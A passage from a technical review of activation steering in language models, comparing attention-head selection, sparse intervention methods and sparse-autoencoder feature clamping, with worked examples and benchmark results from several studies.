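For verse, heads with accurate probes were hardly better than random ones, while causal selection worked much better. For sycophancy, random heads already did well, so the choice of heads mattered less.

These averages include many doses that were too weak or too strong. With the best settings that used fewer than 10% of heads, verse steering succeeded on 94% to 96% of prompts using 8% or 9% of the heads, and sycophancy steering succeeded on every prompt using 1% to 6%. Qwen1.5-14B has 1,600 heads (40 layers of 40), and its best settings used 144 for verse and 32 for sycophancy.

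Those figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to derive the vectors. On prompts from other datasets, success rates fell to 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy. The sycophancy result is also ambiguous because the vector represents a user who hates the haiku. The steered model may be just as sycophantic as before, but towards a user who seems to want criticism.

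The best heads also depend on the operator. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues overwrote head outputs with a scaled average from the verse prompts, instead of adding a difference, heads chosen by probe accuracy did better than heads chosen by replacement. The success rates were 45% versus 20% in Qwen and 33% versus 13% in SOLAR. A ranking of heads obtained with one operator therefore needs retesting before use with another.

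### An accurate probe on a head that does not steer

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation between probing and steering. The study used NormBank, a dataset about social norms in which a behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. The model had to answer A, B or C.

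They trained a probe on each head's output at the last prompt token, at four depths in the model, and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation data. For each selected head, they added the normalised difference between its average outputs for two labels. They tried 8, 16, 32 and 48 heads at four strengths, and kept the combination that moved the answer furthest towards the target label.

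In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe on the best head classified labels with 78.5% accuracy, but no tested combination of heads and dose moved the model's answers towards the target on average. Gao and colleagues had decided beforehand to drop any model without a positive effect, so their further tests of heads covered only Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

### Remapping the answers

Steering worked in those three models, but a higher score for the target answer can have two causes. If the prompts used to build a vector always define A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, a vector from "taboo" to "expected" may steer the model toward the meaning "expected" or just toward the letter C.

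To separate the effect of the meaning from that of the letter, Gao and colleagues kept the vector, the heads and the dose fixed and changed what the letters stand for. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, the vector should raise A relative to B if it carries the meaning, but should still raise C relative to A if it carries the letter. The table gives both effects for every assignment, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of labels. Each number is the change in the log-probability gap between the two answers, minus the change that random vectors cause.

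| Meaning of A, B and C | Effect on the meaning | Effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −2.19 | 6.26 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −3.05 | 6.28 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.14 | 6.27 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 1.71 | 7.34 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | −0.56 | 6.35 |

Under the original assignment, the test cannot separate the effect on the letter from the effect on the meaning. After every remapping, the effect on the letter stayed large, while the effect on the meaning was small or negative.

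To see how close this is to a pure letter effect, suppose each vector raises its target letter by $x/2$, lowers its source letter by $x/2$ and leaves the third alone, with $x$ around 6.3. When all three letters change meaning, as in the second and third rows, the average effect on the meaning should be $-x/2$, or about −3.1. The measured average is −2.6. When only two letters trade meanings, as in the last three rows, the effects for the three pairs of labels should cancel, giving an average of zero. The measured average is 0.4.

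Gao and colleagues ran a more detailed version of the test with residual-stream vectors, replacing the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers and shuffling the order of the options. These vectors also favoured the original letters after every remapping. The effect carried over from C to its counterparts Z and 3 more than it stayed with the position on the page, but it was much weaker with the new symbols. In Gemma it fell from 3.36 with A, B and C to 0.28 with X, Y and Z.

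Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the options appear, nearly removed the effect on the letters but did not strengthen the effect on the meaning, which was already small. Avoiding the letters when building the vector therefore does not guarantee that it will steer the judgement itself.

The problem doesn't arise for every model and task. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect of residual-stream vectors on the meaning was larger under all five remappings. On a test of logical relations between sentences, Qwen also followed the meaning, while the other three models followed the letters. Researchers therefore need to run the remapping test for each model and task.

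Steering that works on multiple-choice answers may also fail in free text, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues tested published residual-stream vectors for sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. The vectors lowered the multiple-choice sycophancy score by 0.48 but raised judges' ratings of written answers by 1.11 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Choosing sites and doses together

The methods described so far rank heads separately and then apply the same strength to all the heads they select. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang instead chooses the sites and a strength for each one jointly. Each candidate $v$ pairs a site $s$ with a direction $u_v$, and the intervention adds $\beta_v u_v$ at that site. Most candidates have $\beta_v = 0$, so they are unused.

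Zhang evaluates the result with three quantities. Let $q$ be the list of changes the experimenter wants, with one or more numbers per prompt, and let $F(\beta)$ be the changes the intervention causes.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Target error | $\lVert q - F(\beta) \rVert / \lVert q \rVert$ |
| Off-target change | Average $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_\beta)$ on unrelated prompts |
| Energy | Average over prompts of $\sum_s \lVert \sum_{v \text{ at } s} \beta_v u_v \rVert^2$ |

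If the targets for two prompts are logit-difference increases of 4 and 2, and the intervention produces increases of 3 and 2, the target error is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. With no intervention, the error is 1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the intervention changes the probabilities for the next token, and is zero if they stay the same. With two possible tokens, a change from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, and a change from 50/50 to 90/10 gives about 0.51.

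The energy of an intervention is the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors added at each site. Adding a vector of length 4 at one site uses an energy of 16, while adding vectors of length 2 at two sites uses $4 + 4 = 8$. If the two smaller vectors together have the same effect as the larger one, splitting the intervention halves its energy.

Testing every combination of sites in the model would take too long, so Zhang first estimates from gradients how much each candidate site would change each output. One selection method, Driver-OMP, starts with no sites and repeatedly adds the one whose effects best match the remaining error. After each addition, it recalculates the strengths for all the selected sites.

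The two prompts above need changes of $(4, 2)$. Per unit of strength, head A changes the outputs by $(1, 0)$ and head B by $(1, 1)$. The method picks head B first because it matches the needed changes better, and gives it strength 3, which produces $(3, 3)$. It then adds head A and recalculates both strengths, because the best strength for B depends on whether A is also in the set. Both heads now get strength 2, which produces exactly $(4, 2)$.

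Coverage-Driver, the other method, gives a candidate credit for moving each output in the requested direction until that output reaches its target. It therefore favours sets that help on many prompts over sets that help a lot on a few. Zhang then fits the strengths jointly and tests the chosen set in the actual model, because the gradient estimates become less reliable as the strengths increase.

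### Name choice and multiple-choice questions

Zhang tested the methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small and on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark in Qwen3-4B. For MMLU, one prompt in each pair swapped the right option with a wrong one, and the target was the option logits from the original prompt. The MMLU candidates were whole modules, not single heads. Each method could use at most eight candidates, and the table gives the average target error.

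| Selection method | Mary and John | Humanities questions | STEM questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Top-ranked candidates | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random candidates | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Greedy search in the actual model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Neither new method was best in every comparison. On the name task, Coverage-Driver did worse than taking the top-ranked candidates. The exam-question results come from three repetitions with eight questions per subject. All the figures were measured on the prompts used to fit the strengths.

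These tasks were also easier than ordinary steering because each direction was the difference between a site's activations on the two prompts in the pair being tested. Adding this difference at strength 1 is the same as activation patching, so the experimenter must already have a prompt that produces the desired answer.

Zhang tested this dependence with attention heads on new exam questions. Coverage-Driver brought the error below 0.4 in all eight repetitions when it used directions from each new pair, but in none when it used directions averaged over the training questions. Adjusting the overall dose by feedback didn't solve the problem. It reached 93 of 96 requested values with pair-specific directions, but only 15 with averaged directions.

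One likely reason is that the right letter differs between questions, so averaging mixes pushes towards different letters. In a separate experiment with whole modules, Driver-OMP's sites transferred well to new questions. They recovered about 99% of the desired change when Zhang refitted the strengths and used directions from the new pairs, but about 2% when Zhang fixed the whole intervention in advance.

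Intervening at only a few sites did not keep the side effects small. Average off-target change ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 for the humanities interventions and from 0.12 to 0.58 for the STEM ones, compared with Zhang's limit of 0.001. The exam experiments didn't penalise off-target change or limit energy when fitting the strengths, so they didn't test whether the full method can keep either low.

### Several heads or one residual-stream vector

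Within one layer, adding fixed vectors to several heads is equivalent to adding a single vector to the residual stream after attention. In the earlier example with two heads, attention writes $(2, 3, 0, 1)$. Adding $(0, 1)$ to head 2's result changes this to $(3, 4, 0, 2)$, which has the same effect as adding $(1, 1, 0, 1)$ directly to the stream. Li and colleagues therefore store the whole intervention in the bias terms of the output matrices, which adds almost no computation.

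Intervening on heads therefore improves on adding a single fixed vector only when the intervention spans several layers or depends on the text. Spreading the change over several layers allows a smaller push at each site, which can reduce the energy. Replacing or zeroing a head's output depends on the text because the size of the change depends on the head's original output, so no single fixed vector can reproduce the effect on every prompt.

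Evidence is mixed on whether steering a small set of heads has fewer side effects than steering all of them. Li and colleagues got better answers from selected heads than from all heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering all heads at $\alpha = 1$ often worked about as well as steering a small set more strongly, and barely lowered accuracy on MMLU. The smallest causally selected sets tended to lower accuracy most, perhaps because each head had to be steered more strongly. However, steering all heads sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not include a residual-stream vector in the comparison. Gao and colleagues tested both heads and the residual stream, but at strengths that don't allow the sizes of the effects to be compared.

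An experimenter who tries one residual-stream vector at 12 layers and 10 doses has 120 settings to test, while the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form about 3.8 trillion possible sets of eight, before any choice of dose. Probes, single-head replacements and gradient estimates avoid this search by scoring heads separately, but they can miss heads that matter only in combination. Zhang's greedy search in the actual model had the lowest error on all three tasks, but it needed many more model runs. As with Huang's candidate heads, the chosen set then needs a final test on prompts not used in the search.

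## Setting the value of a sparse-autoencoder feature

To steer with concept vectors or attention heads, researchers choose a concept and then build directions for it from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from ordinary text, and researchers then work out what each one represents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

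### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest SAE responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek. When the researchers clamped it at ten times its highest value on the SAE's training data, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that this test used a text where the feature was inactive, whereas the researchers had inferred its meaning only from texts where it was active. Anthropic then let the public talk to a model altered this way, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day in May 2024.

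Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Clamping it at three times its maximum on a correct program made the model produce an error message. When a program contained a misspelled variable name, clamping the feature at minus five times its maximum made the model give the result that the corrected program would have produced.

Clamping a feature usually produced interesting effects only at values outside its normal range, mostly between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues suspect that such high values are needed because a concept normally activates several related features together, while clamping changes only one.

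### How clamping changes the state

Take the state $h = (3, 4, 0, 1)$ again, with a new toy dictionary. Two features are active on it, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, and the decoder has no bias. Clamping feature 2 at 10 takes five steps:

1. Encode the state, which gives $f_1 = 3$ and $f_2 = 4$.
2. Decode these values to get the reconstruction $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, and subtract it from $h$ to get the reconstruction error $(0, 0, 0, 1)$.
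3. Change $f_2$ from 4 to 10 and leave $f_1$ alone.
4. Decode the new values, which gives $(3, 10, 0, 0)$.
5. Add the error back. The hook returns $(3, 10, 0, 1)$, and the later layers continue from there.

Now write $\hat h'$ for the decoded vector after feature $k$ has changed to $c$. It differs from the original reconstruction $\hat h$ only in the term for that feature, so

$$h' = \hat h' + (h - \hat h) = h + \big(c - f_k(h)\big)\, d_k$$

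The clamp therefore adds the decoder direction multiplied by the new value minus the old one. In the example, it adds $(10 - 4)\,(0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 6, 0, 0)$. The other features and any decoder bias cancel out. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, this operation needs only feature $k$'s own encoder weights and its decoder direction. With TopK, it requires computing all the features, because whether feature $k$ is active depends on the others.

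The SAE's units can also differ from those of the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the model's activations before training the SAE, so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. If the states in a four-dimensional model have an average squared length of 100, for example, the SAE receives them multiplied by $\sqrt{4/100} = 0.2$. Raising a feature by 6 in the SAE's units then means adding a vector of length $6/0.2 = 30$ to the residual stream.

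Some implementations omit the error. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats adding it back as optional. Without it, the toy state becomes $(3, 10, 0, 0)$, so the intervention also erases the last coordinate. The loss can be considerable in a real model. The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error.

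Dropping the error also invalidates the sham run. Setting feature 2 to its existing value of 4 should do nothing, and with the error it returns exactly $(3, 4, 0, 1)$, but without the error it returns $(3, 4, 0, 0)$. An experiment without the error therefore needs a baseline that also passes through the SAE, or the comparison will mix the effect of the clamp with the damage from reconstruction.

Even with the error kept, clamping one feature can change the values of others when the new state is encoded again. Suppose a third feature turns on when the component along $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$ exceeds 5. On the original state this component is 2.4, so the feature is off. On $(3, 10, 0, 1)$ it is 6, so the feature would be on. "Feature 2 went from 4 to 10" therefore describes the edit exactly, but it may not be the only difference after a second pass through the SAE.

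### Clamping compared with a fixed addition

A simpler way to steer with a feature is to add a fixed multiple of its decoder direction without reading the feature's current value. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can carry out SAE research, defines feature steering this way. This method is the same as adding a concept vector, except that the direction comes from the SAE.

The two operations give the same result on only some tokens. The table shows their results for the toy state and for a second state, $(3, 0, 0, 1)$, on which feature 2 has the value 0. The error is kept throughout.

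| Operation on feature 2 | Value was 4 | Change | Value was 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 10 | $(3, 10, 0, 1)$ | +6 | $(3, 10, 0, 1)$ | +10 |
| Add 6 | $(3, 10, 0, 1)$ | +6 | $(3, 6, 0, 1)$ | +6 |
| Clamp at 0 | $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ | −4 | $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ | 0 |
| Clamp at −5 | $(3, -5, 0, 1)$ | −9 | $(3, -5, 0, 1)$ | −5 |

Clamping a feature to a value $c$ changes it by $c - f_k(h)$, which depends on the token. Adding a fixed amount changes the feature equally at every token, although its final value then varies. A fixed addition therefore gives a simpler answer key for a test case about the strength of a perturbation, since one number describes the change everywhere. With a clamp, the experimenter should record $c$ and also $c - f_k(h)$ at every altered position.

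The difference between clamping and adding matters most at moderate strengths. If $M$ is the feature's maximum, clamping at $10M$ moves a state by $9M$ to $10M$ for any value in the normal range, while adding $10M$ always moves it by $10M$. The two are therefore almost the same at the strength used in the Golden Gate demonstration. At $c = M$, however, the clamp leaves the state unchanged on tokens where the feature is already at its maximum and moves it by up to $M$ on other tokens.

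Adding a fixed amount to a feature and clamping it at $c$ can also produce different feature values during generation. If steering leads the model to write about the bridge, the new text may activate the bridge feature by itself. A fixed addition then adds to this natural activation, whereas a clamp holds the total at $c$.

### Suppressing a feature

Setting $c = 0$ suppresses a feature by subtracting its current contribution, $f_k(h)\, d_k$, from the state. When the feature is inactive, this contribution is zero, so the intervention leaves the state unchanged and the run is effectively a sham run.

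This happens often because SAE features are sparse. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is less than 0.001% of the features in the largest dictionary. A randomly chosen feature is therefore a poor control for suppression, because zeroing it will almost always do nothing. A better control is a feature active on the same token with a similar value, because the two changes then have about the same length.

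The state can have a component along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive. With a JumpReLU encoder, any component below the threshold is part of the reconstruction error, so zeroing the feature leaves that component in place and later layers can still read it. Related features may also carry some of the same information. The concept may therefore still be present in the state even if suppressing the feature doesn't change the output.

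Clamping a feature to a negative value does more than remove it. The encoder never produces negative values, but the decoder accepts them and reverses the feature's direction. This moves the state away from the feature even on tokens where the feature was inactive, as the last row of the table shows. Templeton and colleagues used a negative clamp in their experiment with the faulty program, so their result is evidence about pushing against the error direction, which is a stronger change than removing the error signal.

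### Features against difference-of-means vectors and prompts

A feature direction is useful for steering only if it does something that a simpler vector can't. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had already steered the model successfully and, for each, built a difference-of-means vector from only a few examples of the concept. Two of these vectors, for gender bias and agreement, worked about as well as the features. The other five, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, had no useful effect at any strength the researchers tried.

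The comparison favoured the features because the researchers had chosen ones that worked well and had used very little data to build the competing vectors. They acknowledge that with more examples the vectors might work as well or better. In their view, features are valuable mainly because they can reveal directions nobody had thought to look for.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE features. Every concept therefore had a matching feature, at least according to its label. For the methods that needed training data, they generated 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it.

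The steered model answered ten general instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on the other five. A language model gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

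which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. The table gives the average results.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
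| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a single direction that both detects a concept and steers the model towards it. ReFT-r1 steers fairly well with one direction per concept, so the low scores for SAE features don't come from a general limit on adding vectors.

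Difference-of-means vectors beat SAE features in 58.7% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The advantage was clear at the earlier layer of each model and small at the later one. Prompting did far better than both. A prompt is therefore the obvious way to make a model talk about a subject, but it can't replace a hidden perturbation in a test case because the model can read it.

The SAE scores may be close to those of an unsteered model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores of 0.16 to 0.17 for unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 50 concepts. These figures come from a different setup, and some of the weaker methods in Wu and colleagues' test scored 0.10 or less, so the unsteered baseline in their test may be lower. Without an unsteered run on the same concepts, a score of 0.165 is hard to interpret.

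### Selecting features by their effect

The last row of the table suggests why the features did badly. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but did not improve steering. Like the attention heads with accurate probes, a feature can respond to a concept without causing the model to express it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by an output score, which measures how strongly a feature affects what the model writes. Most features in Gemma 2 scored highly either for responding to a concept or for producing it, but few did both. On Gemma-2-9B, filtering by output score raised the SAE results to nearly three times those of Wu and colleagues. At layer 31, the filtered features scored best among methods that alter activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's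 score. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because each concept in this dataset has one assigned feature, so removing weak features can also remove difficult concepts.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then matched the feature to the tag it predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best matches. They clamped these features in Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, at 20 strengths from 100 to 575, and added back the reconstruction error.

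With tags from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA, which had reached roughly 0.6 on this model in Wu and colleagues' test. Prompting still did better. With an "alcohol" feature clamped, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature clamped, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

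Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels and got low scores similar to those of Wu and colleagues. The improvement therefore comes largely from their choice of features and labels. The choice of features helped even without better labels, since the chosen features did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so matching features to human tags already found many that could steer.

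Two other differences, the choice of strength and the use of clamping, explain less than they might seem to. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe that earlier study as using one strength for all features. The newer study did, however, use 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, which makes the choice less noisy. Clamping does not seem to be the decisive factor either, since Wu and colleagues found it less effective than the fixed addition they used in their main test.

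The studies also chose features differently. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts and measured how well the assigned features produced them, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features with the clearest matches and measured how well those worked. Both results can be true if only a minority of the dictionary's features steer well. The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because LoRA's score comes from the earlier concepts and nobody retrained it on the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with SAE features.

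The judge adds some uncertainty. Clamping a "cavalry" feature made the model write about a horse in an answer about a chicken, and the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen compared the judge with a small group of students and found no clear evidence that it favoured one steering method.

### Where the activations come from

Both kinds of steering depend on the activations that researchers use to build a vector or find a feature. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of these activations for 20 targets: 11 everyday concepts such as "coffee", seven emotions and styles, refusing to answer, and giving false or nonsensical answers. They used 16 source prompts for each target and tested the steered model on general questions. They counted an answer as a success only if it expressed the target and remained readable.

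For SAE steering, they encoded the source activations, found the features that were consistently active, then added each feature's decoder direction separately and kept the best one. The table gives success rates for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the four groups of targets. "Last token" means the final token of the source text, and "average" means the average over all its tokens.

| Source of the activations | Difference of means | SAE feature |
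|---|---|---|
| Prompt requesting the target, last token | 76.7% | 70.2% |
| Prompt requesting the target, average | 64.3% | 49.0% |
| Prompt and answer, last token | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| Prompt and answer, average | 78.6% | 53.2% |
| Answer only, last token | 49.6% | 23.2% |
| Answer only, average | 32.4% | 20.7% |

Difference-of-means vectors had the higher average in every row, but the source of the activations mattered more than the method. The same procedure for finding SAE features succeeded 20.7% or 70.2% of the time, depending on which text and token they came from. Ye and colleagues argue that the best states come from just before the model produces the target behaviour, when it is preparing to act on the request. States from a finished answer reflect what the text contains, which is a less reliable guide to what will make the model produce it again.

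In the earlier benchmark, Wu and colleagues built their difference-of-means vectors from texts in which the response contained the concept but the instruction didn't ask for it. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that such texts are a weak source, so the benchmark may have underestimated simple vectors as well as SAE features.

The results also depend on the type of target. With activations from the last token of the prompt, SAE features did slightly better on everyday concepts (76.1% against 70.9%) and refusal (58.8% against 53.7%). They did worse on emotions and styles (83.3% against 93.4%) and much worse on false or nonsensical answers (62.9% against 88.6%). A single feature may be enough to make a model mention coffee, while a behaviour such as answering falsely may involve several features.

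All these rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength using the same questions they reported results on. The rates also can't be compared with the benchmark scores, because a readable answer that expressed the target counted as a full success even if it ignored the question. Ye and colleagues didn't include prompting in this comparison, so the study doesn't affect the finding that prompts work best.

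### Available SAEs and the cost of training

An experimenter can build a difference-of-means vector at any layer from a few dozen texts. Clamping a feature requires an SAE for that particular model and layer. Since outsiders can't access Claude's activations, most public experiments use small open-weight models:

| Model | Public SAEs | Residual-stream layers used |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 10 and 20 |
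| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 17, 20, 31 and 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope and others | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27 in one set for the instruction-tuned model |

These are the sites used in the results above and in one further collection. Gemma Scope covers more sites than are listed here. Even popular models can lack a suitable open SAE. In July 2026, Ye and colleagues reported none for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and left the model out of their SAE tests.

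A published SAE may also fit the model only approximately. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues had to apply SAEs trained on the base model to the instruction-tuned version. Before using such an SAE, an experimenter can measure its reconstruction error on the test prompts. The features also need labels. Wu and colleagues couldn't use Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma-2-27B because there was no public list of labels for them.

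Templeton and colleagues explain that the computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Their largest SAE had 32 times as many features as their smallest, so each training step took about 32 times as much computation. But about 65% of the largest SAE's features were inactive across a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2% of the smallest's, so the largest had only about 11 times as many active features.

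Training a sparse autoencoder takes about $12\,dM$ operations per token, counting the forward and backward passes through the encoder and decoder. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model with $d = 3{,}584$, a dictionary of $M = 131{,}072$ features needs about 5.6 billion operations per token. A modern data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take roughly four hours per billion tokens. Running the language model up to its middle layer to produce the activations would take roughly another six hours.

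Training one SAE at one layer on several billion tokens would therefore take one such GPU a few days. Trial runs to set the learning rate and the sparsity penalty add to this time, and training an SAE for every layer multiplies it by the number of layers. The learned features then still need labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's whole experiment, including labelling and steering tests, took less than 24 hours on a single machine for most forums, but it produced at most 50 labelled features per forum and layer.

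## How well a feature's label and a perturbation's size predict the effect

SAE features usually come with a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "code errors". Researchers write these labels by looking at texts in which a feature is active, so a label may not describe what happens when an experimenter changes the feature. This makes the label an uncertain guide to the correct answer in a test case that depends on the effect of the change. The length of the added vector is an uncertain guide too, because vectors of equal length can have very different effects.

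### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers run the language model and the SAE over a large body of text and collect the passages where the feature reaches its highest values. A person or another language model then describes what the passages have in common.

SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, scores such descriptions automatically. A language model writes the description from some of the passages, then predicts which passages in a new set activate the feature. If it classifies 8 of 10 new passages correctly, the interpretability score is 0.8. A high score means the description describes well when the feature is active. The test doesn't change the feature, so the score is not direct evidence about the feature's effects.

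As a second check, researchers often steer with the feature once, at a typical strength, and see whether the output fits the label.

### A label that fits only some doses

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that a single steering run can miss much of what a feature does. They scaled a feature's decoder direction to length one and added multiples of it at every token of the prompt and the answer. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active in sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label also described the feature's effect, raising the feature should produce more disclaimers and lowering it should produce fewer.

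They tested this with eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 answers to each question at every dose. The table compares the results with those for a second feature, labelled "humans creating art", which they tested on other prompts. The model's states had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts, so a dose of 500 is roughly a third of the length of a typical state.

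| Dose | Disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | Art feature: answers with philosophical words |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 98.6% |
| 1000 | 0% | 91.7% |

The art feature's effect rises and falls with the dose over most of the range. Steering the disclaimer feature, however, made disclaimers rarer in both directions. At a dose of 500, the model replaced them with musings about its own contemplation and introspection. But only 12 of those 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering, so part of the change comes from general damage to the model's output.

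Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had labelled one feature in Gemma-2-2B as a disclaimer combined with comparisons to humans. At a dose of −200, about a quarter of the average state's length, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Most of these answers were fluent, and their vocabulary was as varied as usual. The label predicted the drop in disclaimers but not the shift to "we".

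It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further switch that left the text coherent. They attribute this to Qwen, whose text is already degraded at the doses that change its manner of speaking. Experimenters therefore need to check a feature's label at the dose they intend to use in a test case.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

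Even if some labels fail, SAEs with better labels might still be better for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed the interpretability score on 1,000 features. They then steered with 100 of these features and scored the answers from 0 to 2, using the same harmonic mean as AxBench.

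They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. This takes every pair of SAEs and checks whether the one with better labels also steers better. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the 4,005 pairs, $\tau$ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

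The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320 active features and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each value comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 clearly differs from zero.

The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't measure whether features with better labels are also better for steering within the same SAE. A dictionary can have a high average score and still contain many well-described features that barely affect the output.

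### Choosing features by what they do to the output

The output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* measures a feature's effect directly. To compute it, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov first pass the feature's decoder direction through the final Norm and the unembedding matrix. The 20 tokens with the highest logits represent what the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the representative token that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the steered run gets

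$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is this value minus the value without steering. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a rank of 2 and a probability of 0.3, $P$ is almost exactly 0.3. The rank hardly matters when a token has a sizeable probability, because such a token is always near the top of a large vocabulary.

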